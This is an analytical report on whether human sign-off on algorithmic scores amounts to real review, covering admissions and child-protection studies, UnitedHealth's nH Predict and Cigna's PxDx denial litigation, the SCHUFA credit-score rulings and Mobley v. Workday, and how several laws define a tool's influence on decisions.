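The most direct test of whether experts follow a particular score comes from college admissions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained one model on a single year of past decisions and another on two years, and the models predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. Each gave a score from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from.

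When the scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant, and larger gaps between the scores had no consistent effect.

This supports the factual claim for an applicant whose officer happened to see the less favorable score, but less strongly than it first appears. With a standard error of 0.33 points, the result is compatible with anything from a slight negative effect to a gain of about 1.1 points. Only 4% of applicants get in, so a gain of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The two scores were also usually only one or two steps apart, and a larger error might have more influence. Because every application came with a score, the experiment can't show how officers would have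 decided without one.

### What staff need to catch an error

| Setting | Information besides the output | Time | What it took to depart from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the county's own records | Enough to look through the records | A supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label |
| Colorado trial | The report, the family's history and colleagues' knowledge | Minutes per family | Nothing |
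| VioGén-2 | The woman's account and whatever else police collect | A rating before she leaves, then up to 72 hours | Evidence the form doesn't cover, and only to raise the rating |
| College admissions | Essays, references and school background | Limited by a growing number of applications | Nothing |

No study varied these conditions one at a time, but having information from outside the tool seems to matter most. Staff in all three American settings had such information. In Allegheny, it helped them reduce racial disparity as well as deal with the tool's fault. Cheng and colleagues, as summarized by Lee and colleagues, found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' judgment, compared with 20% for the tool alone.

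More time should help, but the Colorado teams improved their decisions with only minutes for each family, perhaps because several people shared the job of looking things up. Allegheny's screeners rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels even though they needed approval to do so. Without that requirement, they might have rejected more, including some that were correct.

A Spanish officer often has little to check the rating against, because the woman's account is the main source for both the form and his judgment. If she leaves something out, the rating and his judgment can both be wrong in the same way. A woman from southern Spain whom The New York Times calls Luz repeatedly got a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Some of the officers knew her personally. Her rating rose to extreme, with round-the-clock protection, only after she worked with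 a lawyer who specialized in such cases.

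## UnitedHealth and Cigna: doctors' signatures on insurance denials

American health insurers may refuse to pay for care that they consider medically unnecessary. Nurses and software can sort the requests, but a doctor generally has to approve a refusal on medical grounds. Medicare's rules, the laws of many states and some insurance contracts require this because deciding whether a particular patient needs a treatment takes medical judgment. When patients complain that software cut off their care, the insurer can also respond that a doctor approved the refusal. UnitedHealth and Cigna have both given that response and are now defending it in court. An insurer, unlike Allegheny County's child-protection office, saves money when its staff refuse requests, so it matters what it rewards them for.

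The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, but only while the patient needs daily skilled nursing or therapy that they can't practically get elsewhere. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same services, but they may check the need before the patient moves in (prior authorization) and again during the stay.

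### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, runs these checks for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will stay and how much therapy they will need, and gives a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in a 2023 series, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

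The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at Berkeley, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay. Their early departures shorten the estimates for later patients. Even an accurate average would be too short for patients who recover more slowly than similar patients do.

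In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and nursing homes and can approve more care but can't deny it. According to the memorandum, if a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, decides. UnitedHealth says that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, which it describes as a guide that helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home.

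At least one medical director did cite a prediction. In 2019, Frances Walter, 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder, and nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and she got her denial two days later. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

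Walter's insurer was a different company, and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth. A doctor can also cite a figure without needing it to reach a decision, as the judge in *Loomis* said he had done. But Walter's records show that the person deciding about coverage could see the prediction and treat it as a reason.

### Targets of 3% and then 1%

STAT also obtained internal documents showing how NaviHealth assessed its coordinators. In 2022 they had to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 within less than 1%. The company calculated the difference across all of a coordinator's patients, so one patient could stay well past the predicted date if others left early.

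In practice the margin was small. One coordinator had 27 patients, and the software estimated 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, their total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed it. At 3% the margin would be almost 14 days. But the change from 3% to 1% may overstate how much the target tightened, because the 2023 figure included patients who soon went home or back to the hospital, and the 2022 document didn't mention them. Those patients' unused days would give the coordinator more room.

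Former employees told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist NaviHealth fired in 2023, said she had missed her length-of-stay target, other goals and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth replied that it looks at many aspects of a clinician's work and does not apply the target to individual patients. It called the claim that it gives staff incentives to use the tool to deny care "false". STAT spoke to only a few former employees, most of them anonymous, so their accounts may not be typical. But the documents confirm that the target existed, and UnitedHealth does not deny this, though it disputes how much the target mattered.

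A target like this can make a recommendation nearly binding, even if no rule requires staff to follow it. Suppose a coordinator thinks a patient needs five more days. She can approve them, but doing so counts against her target, while sending the case to a doctor with a recommendation to deny doesn't. She also assembles the medical records the doctor will read. The doctor may have no target and may never look at the prediction, but still receives more cases for denial, prepared by someone with a reason to end the stay. A number in a performance review at NaviHealth could therefore have an effect similar to a supervisor's power at ICE to overrule an officer who departed from the risk tool.

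The target also makes it harder to judge the tool. If staff work to end stays on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave.

### The date of the review

The prediction can affect a denial even if the doctor never sees it. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, but says they use their clinical judgment to set the schedule. STAT reported that NaviHealth told coordinators to time the reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

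Suppose a doctor reviews a case on day 17 because the software projected a 17-day stay, and she finds that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. Without the prediction, the review might have come on day 24, and the insurer would have paid for another week. The doctor can truthfully say that she applied Medicare's criteria and ignored the prediction, even though the prediction shortened the stay. If she applied the criteria correctly, the patient lost only a week that Medicare doesn't cover. So showing that the tool led to the denial doesn't show that the denial was wrong.

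Some denials look wrong. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that doctors were ending coverage for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told the coordinators that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

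If the supervisor was right, that doctor's review was nominal, but the remark doesn't show how the other doctors worked. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said that NaviHealth's doctors typically had little information about his patients. He also said he often persuaded them to approve care, so they evidently had the power to approve it.

### The Senate's figures

In October 2024, staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the report for the finding that the denial rate more than doubled after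 the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

nH Predict was only part of what changed, although the timing is suspicious. According to STAT, NaviHealth also had rules that stopped coordinators from approving skilled care for most permanent nursing home residents, and for patients with certain wounds or cognitive problems. Coordinators had to send these requests to the medical directors, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed this and said it sent doctors the complex cases. If the employees are right, the rules could have raised the denial rate even without the software.

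The Senate figures also concern requests for care that had not yet begun, while nH Predict was used mainly in deciding how long a stay should last. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on the tool to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used it in those reviews since May 2023, which suggests that coordinators did use it before then. The figures therefore support the claim that patients faced more denials under NaviHealth's management, but they can't show how many of those denials the software caused.

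### The alleged 90% error rate

Posts about the lawsuit often say that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the figure comes from the patients' complaint, which bases it on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which The Hospitalist repeats.

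If patients appeal 0.2% of 10,000 denials and win 90% of the appeals, they file 20 appeals and win 18. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials, so anywhere from almost none to almost all of them could be wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate of the error rate for all denials. But some of the patients with the best cases may have been too ill to appeal, or may have had no relative to do it for them.

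The 90% is also a share of denials rather than of predictions, so it leaves out every patient whose predicted date caused no dispute. One patient can account for several reversals. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals against NaviHealth within weeks and lost the third. He went home with a fever, returned to the hospital the next day, and spent three weeks there recovering from meningitis.

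Appeals bodies can also be wrong. Dolores Millam had a broken leg and could not put weight on it when UnitedHealth stopped paying, a few days after the date nH Predict had projected. She appealed to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer, and lost both times. A judge later found that UnitedHealth should have paid for her whole stay, which had cost almost $40,000.

The 0.2% figure does not seem to fit nursing home stays either. In 2022, Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals of decisions to end rehab services. If those were only 0.2% of such decisions, insurers would have ended rehab more than 113 million times that year, in a program with about 31 million members. According to figures Potter cites, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million prior authorization denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers or reviewers therefore reversed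 about a tenth of all denials, but the share that deserved reversal could be much higher.

Measuring the error rate would require independent doctors to examine a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed. To test nH Predict itself, they would also have to judge, without seeing its projected date, when patients were ready to leave.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehab and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors.

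In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the court has to decide whether the company kept that promise.

The sign-off defense is therefore the central issue in the case. Whether it succeeds depends on the contract, unlike in the SCHUFA and Workday cases, which concern credit scores and hiring. UnitedHealth treats the issue as whether nH Predict replaced its doctors. If that is the issue, UnitedHealth could win by showing that a doctor examined each file, even if the software had set the date and a target had influenced the coordinator's recommendation. The patients could answer that a doctor who merely defers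 to a prediction hasn't made a decision. The contract's wording is consistent with both interpretations, although a member who read it would probably expect the doctor to do more than sign.

UnitedHealth asked to limit initial evidence to the named patients, but the court refused. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers projected savings from buying NaviHealth and records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. These documents could show whether the targets mattered as much as former employees claim. UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial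 case*.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's source code or the data behind it. This makes sense for a contract claim, since the code could show how the software produced the 17-day figure but not what a doctor did with it. A record of how long doctors spent on each file would be more useful.

The case was still far from trial in the fall of 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins told both sides on September 1 to propose later deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint.

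The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defense, which generally bars courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defense responds to one way the patients calculate their losses. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) calls this a "price premium", the amount that members overpaid for insurance because of UnitedHealth's alleged misconduct. On that theory, a patient might recover money without proving that a denial was medically wrong. No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict took the place of UnitedHealth's doctors.

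### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx, handles simpler decisions about cheaper care, typically tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars each. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim matches the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that condition. If they don't match, it flags the claim, and company doctors sign the denials in batches, according to former employees in a ProPublica investigation cited by Consumer Action (2023).

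ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor from that report: "We literally click and submit." The doctor added that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. The average could include some longer reviews, but if the doctors had spent two minutes on each of those and no time on the rest, they could have reviewed at most 1% of the claims.

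So for nearly all of these claims, no doctor can have read the patient's records. Cigna says the system automatically approves claims with the right codes, so without the flag it would have paid most of these claims, and a doctor who didn't open the file had no separate reason to refuse. The system's output was therefore a cause of nearly every denial. That conclusion is more certain here than for any other tool with a human sign-off in these cases.

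The time record doesn't show that the denials were wrong. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor can correctly refuse it in a second. Other patients' records may have shown a good reason for the test, or a clinic may have typed the wrong code. Only a review of the records could tell these cases apart. Spending longer wouldn't guarantee a correct decision, but it would give the doctor a chance to notice a mistake.

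Cigna told ProPublica reporters Rucker, Miller and Armstrong that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The company has also said publicly that PxDx only matches codes and doesn't use AI. That may well be true, and it could matter for laws that cover only AI. But it makes no difference to causation, because a simple list can lead to a denial just as a complex model can.

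Cigna bears most of the responsibility for any wrong denials, since it built a process in which a doctor could deny 50 claims without opening a file. The doctors are also responsible, because they signed medical decisions they hadn't made. A former official who helped design the system said that the team worried about a "legal gray zone" but that Cigna's lawyers approved the system.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

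Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They allege that its policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that the directors weren't reviewing the claims. Cigna replied that the lawsuits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case, and the rest went ahead.

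Morbey and Nicholson (2026), in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*, updated the court for both sides in August. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were testifying for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The stipulation lists two plaintiffs, down from six in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The court has not ruled on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims properly, or whether the denials were correct.

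### Rules on who must decide

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's history, the patient's individual circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's doctor. Insurers may still use software in the process, as long as it doesn't rely solely on data about a group of patients. Cigna could not escape the law by saying that PxDx is too simple to be AI, because the law also covers other software. It might argue that a mismatched code has nothing to do with medical necessity.

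SB 1120 addresses the problem at Cigna better than the one at UnitedHealth, because it requires a doctor to consider the patient's history, which can't be done in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time for a review and has no rule on performance targets, so an insurer could require a doctor's decision in every case and still press its staff to end care on a predicted date. The law also offers little help to patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

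Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, and barred them from using an algorithm that doesn't account for the patient's circumstances. A physician or other appropriate health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but that the prediction "alone" can't justify ending care, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. A doctor could still reassess the patient on the predicted date and give the prediction some weight.

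NaviHealth changed some of its practices before the new rules took effect. Its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in 2023, and on November 8 it told them they no longer had to follow its "very strict parameters" for those requests. Federal audits were due to begin in January. The company said the November change followed an internal review and was unrelated to government scrutiny, but the timing suggests the audits may have influenced it.

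Neither change shows that patients got more care or that doctors reviewed denials more carefully. The patients in the *Lokken* case allege denials as late as March 2024, after the new rules took effect, although the court hasn't tested those allegations. Comparing stays before and after January 2024 would give better evidence. If staff were working toward the predicted date, an unusual number of stays should have ended on or just before it, and that number should have fallen if the rules gave doctors and coordinators more freedom. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce data on the proposed class's claims, which may make this comparison possible.

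## SCHUFA and Workday: when the law treats a score as the decision

California's insurance law requires a doctor to decide, but many other laws on automated decisions apply only if software decides alone or influences the decision enough. A company can argue that such a law doesn't cover its product because its customers make the final choice. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument about its scores and lost in the EU's highest court in 2023. Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants, is making a similar argument in a California court.

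### SCHUFA's score and the bank's refusal

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she said was wrong. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in her case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

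Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Anyone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

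On an ordinary reading of the law, SCHUFA had a good argument. If a bank employee reads a score and refuses a loan, the decision is not solely automated, and SCHUFA, which produced the score automatically, did not refuse the loan.

The judges answered that calculating the score can itself be a decision. The word "solely" then applies to the calculation, which a computer does alone. The bank's conduct matters only for the remaining condition, that the decision significantly affects the person. A score meets that condition if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

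The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain the score, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get it, and two companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

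The ruling depends on how much scores influence banks' lending decisions, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out soon afterward. The CJEU did not investigate this itself but accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding. The refusal rate among people with low scores only measures how often banks' decisions agree with the scores, since banks might have refused many of these people anyway because of their income or debts. But according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Wiesbaden court had also observed that a poor score almost always led to a refusal even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. That is evidence of influence because the bank had other reasons to accept these applicants.

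The judges also wrote that the score must play a "determining role", which sounds like the test in *Loomis*. But the Wisconsin justices relied on one judge's account of his own reasons, while the European judges relied on what usually happens to people with low scores. After someone complains, a decision-maker can adjust his stated reasons more easily than evidence of what usually happens.

The judgment did not establish that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have got the loan. A score treated as a decision can still be legal if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about Germany's existing scoring law, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation. A new provision took effect on November 20, 2026. PayTechLaw said the draft was meant to provide a specific legal basis for calculating scores.

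### Proving that the bank relied on the score

When OQ's case reached Luxembourg, it already included a finding about lenders. Later claimants had to supply their own evidence, and German courts disagreed about how much they needed. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. The claimant had documented several refusals and won €3,000. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich wanted specific proof that the score had determined the particular decision, noting that German law requires lenders to look at income and assets too.

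A refused applicant can rarely provide such proof, because the bank has the file. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with this problem on October 21, 2026. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the case began when SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had passed on about him in the previous year. For inquiries from the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain the differences.

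The federal judges agreed that calculating a score is a decision, but held that the man had a right to an explanation only if a company had relied heavily on the score in dealing with him. An appeal court in Dresden had thought this didn't matter, so the judges sent his case and three similar ones back to it. They also made reliance much easier to prove. If an applicant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavorable decision followed soon after, a court will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that.

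SCHUFA's side also made an argument similar to the sign-off defense, that a bank's refusal should count as its own assessment because banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves. The judges replied that this duty doesn't show how much weight the score has in practice. The same reply works against a police department or benefits office that cites its own rule as proof that staff decided for themselves.

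In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) calls the presumption a lightning-and-thunder rule. She thinks it stops banks and SCHUFA from sending rejected customers back and forth. But timing is weak evidence of influence, since banks routinely get a score before they decide on a loan. The presumption would seem to apply even to a man with an excellent score who is refused because he has just lost his job. SCHUFA could probably rebut it by pointing to his score. If he had a mediocre score and a low income, SCHUFA would need to know the bank's reasons to rebut it.

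The rule is still defensible, because SCHUFA can ask its customers to record their reasons and an applicant cannot. But it will sometimes lead a court to attribute a refusal to the score when the bank would have refused anyway.

Hubrig's main complaint is that someone whose score contains a mistake has to lose a loan or a flat before he can get a full explanation of how SCHUFA weighed his data. This order follows from the European judgment, which treated the score as a decision only because it affected what someone else did. But it is a poor way to prevent errors, because the explanation comes after the damage.

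It is easier to prove that a score determined a decision when no one at the company using the score reviews it. An Austrian applied online to an energy supplier, which confirmed the application and rejected it about a minute later. Austria's data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement, according to datenschutz notizen. In September 2025 the authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring the applicant for such automated decisions without consent.

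### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, and he alleges that the software disadvantages people like him. Most of his claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

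American discrimination law has no equivalent of Article 22, so the case does not depend on whether a decision was solely automated. The first issue is whether the law covers Workday at all. Law and the Workplace (2025) notes that Mobley doesn't claim Workday was his employer. Workday argues that it supplies software, and that its customers set job requirements and decide whom to hire. According to Midpage, some customers can also switch Workday's AI features on or off.

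In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let him argue that it acted as an agent of the employers. Under this theory, whoever does traditional hiring work that an employer has handed over is liable too. She found it plausible that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

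Lin's decision was partly meant to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The European judges had a similar worry about dividing a decision between two companies. But an agent can take part in a decision without determining it, so software can meet Lin's test with less influence than "draws strongly" requires. The employer also remains liable under her test, so the recruiter's final choice doesn't by itself protect either company.

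Mobley once got a rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing makes it unlikely that a recruiter had read his application, but it doesn't show that an AI score was the reason. Employers can also have Workday's software apply their own simple rules, such as rejecting everyone who answers "no" to a question about a license.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which rejected applicants aged 40 and over, possibly millions of people, can choose to join. She reasoned that they had enough in common because Mobley had alleged a single policy, Workday's use of its recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* stresses that this is preliminary. Workday can ask her to reconsider after both sides have exchanged evidence. Seyfarth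 observes that at this stage she gave Mobley's description of the products more weight than Workday's evidence.

Workday challenged the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Two federal appeal courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and on July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case is over. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists that refusal and an earlier ruling, in June, that kept the plaintiffs' California law claims in the case.

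Headlines have made these rulings sound more important than they are. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up an order of March 6, 2026, as "not much, carry on". Lin, like the judge in *Osorio*, assumed the allegations were true when she refused to dismiss several claims. She has not found that Workday's software discriminates or that it kept Mobley from getting a job.

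The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the discrimination laws, supported Mobley early in the case. But Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate-impact theory in its own enforcement. The order does not prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

### Where Workday's argument could return

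Even if Workday counts as an agent, the plaintiffs have to show that its software caused a disparity. Suppose an employer that uses the software gets 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones, and its recruiters interview 100 of the older group and 150 of the younger. If they would have interviewed the same numbers without the scores, the software was part of the process but did not cause the gap. If they would have interviewed 140 older applicants and 150 younger ones without the scores, the software caused most of the gap.

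At that point, what recruiters do with the output matters a great deal. Workday could show that many customers had switched the features off, or that their recruiters read applications before looking at any score. The plaintiffs could show that recruiters never opened the applications of people with low scores. Recruiters' practices will probably vary between employers, which could also help Workday argue that the applicants have too little in common for a single case.

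The best evidence would come from employers that began using the software on a known date, or from random changes in what recruiters see, as in Dane County. Without either, both sides will probably have to argue from agreement rates.

### One recruiter under six rules

Suppose hiring software ranks the applicants for an office job and marks the bottom 100 for rejection. A recruiter approves 95 of the rejections and moves the other five people forward. Her agreement rate with the software is 95% whether she read all 100 applications before looking at the ranking or clicked through the list in five minutes and picked out five people who had worked for companies she likes.

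If each of these laws applied to her, the result would depend on different facts:

| Rule | Operative words | What her case depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Whether she really reviewed the applications, or whether the ranking itself counts as the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | What the software is for, since ranking applicants involves profiling |
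| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Whether the ranking outweighs every other criterion |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Whether the ranking played a meaningful part |
| California, privacy rules | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | What she knew, what she looked at and whether she could change the result |
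| California, employment rules | "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | Whether the software helped her decide at all |

Under the GDPR, five overrides would help the employer but not settle the matter. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision. If the recruiter only clicked, a regulator could treat her approval as a formality, and under some of the official guidance Green reviewed, very high agreement counts against the employer. An applicant could also cite the SCHUFA judgment and argue that the ranking was already a decision. It is uncertain whether that would work, because the judges were dealing with a credit agency that kept its method from the bank, whereas an employer may have chosen the ranking criteria itself.

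The EU AI Act lists software for recruiting and selecting people among its high-risk uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and that performs a limited task such as preparing for a human assessment. According to the Act's preamble, such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. This is close to a test of the tool's influence on the decision. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks applicants by evaluating their personal data profiles them, so it remains high-risk however carefully the recruiter reviews the results.

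Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, appears not to change this test. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists several changes, including a ban on explicit deepfakes and new rules on registering high-risk systems, but none concerning "materially influencing". The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the EU's legislative process in July.

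New York City's law requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools, a public summary of the results and notice to applicants. Under the city's rules, employers use a tool to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment only when they rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

An employer can stay below that threshold and still let the software decide most cases. Suppose it gives equal weight to the software's score, an applicant's experience and the recruiter's impression, each out of 10. Most applicants get a 6 or a 7 for experience and impression, but the software's scores run from 1 to 10. An applicant with two 7s and a software score of 2 totals 16, while one with two 6s and a software score of 9 totals 21. The second applicant gets the interview, even though the recruiter rated the first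 higher on both other criteria. Formally, the software's score has no more weight than the other two, so the employer can say that the law doesn't apply.

Colorado's test is closer to the facts. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people or, in the National Law Review's paraphrase, play a meaningful role in them. A ranking that marked 100 people for rejection would probably be covered, unless the employer could show that the recruiter had reached her decisions without it. Her final approval would not be enough to exempt the ranking.

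However, applicants covered by the new law would get less protection than under the old one. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the new law drops impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It focuses on notices, explanations after an unfavorable decision and a limited set of rights. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists record-keeping and human review. The law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

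California has two sets of rules that treat the recruiter differently. The state's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions begin in January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement takes a tool outside that definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The recruiter would not meet this standard by clicking through 100 names in five minutes. If she read every application and could reject any recommendation, the tool would fall outside the definition, even if the ranking had changed 30 of her decisions.

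The state's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, have no such threshold. They cover a computational process that merely "facilitates" a human decision about a job. The recruiter's employer therefore can't avoid them by proving she was careful, though her care might help the employer show that nobody was discriminated against.

### Adding a reviewer to stay outside the law

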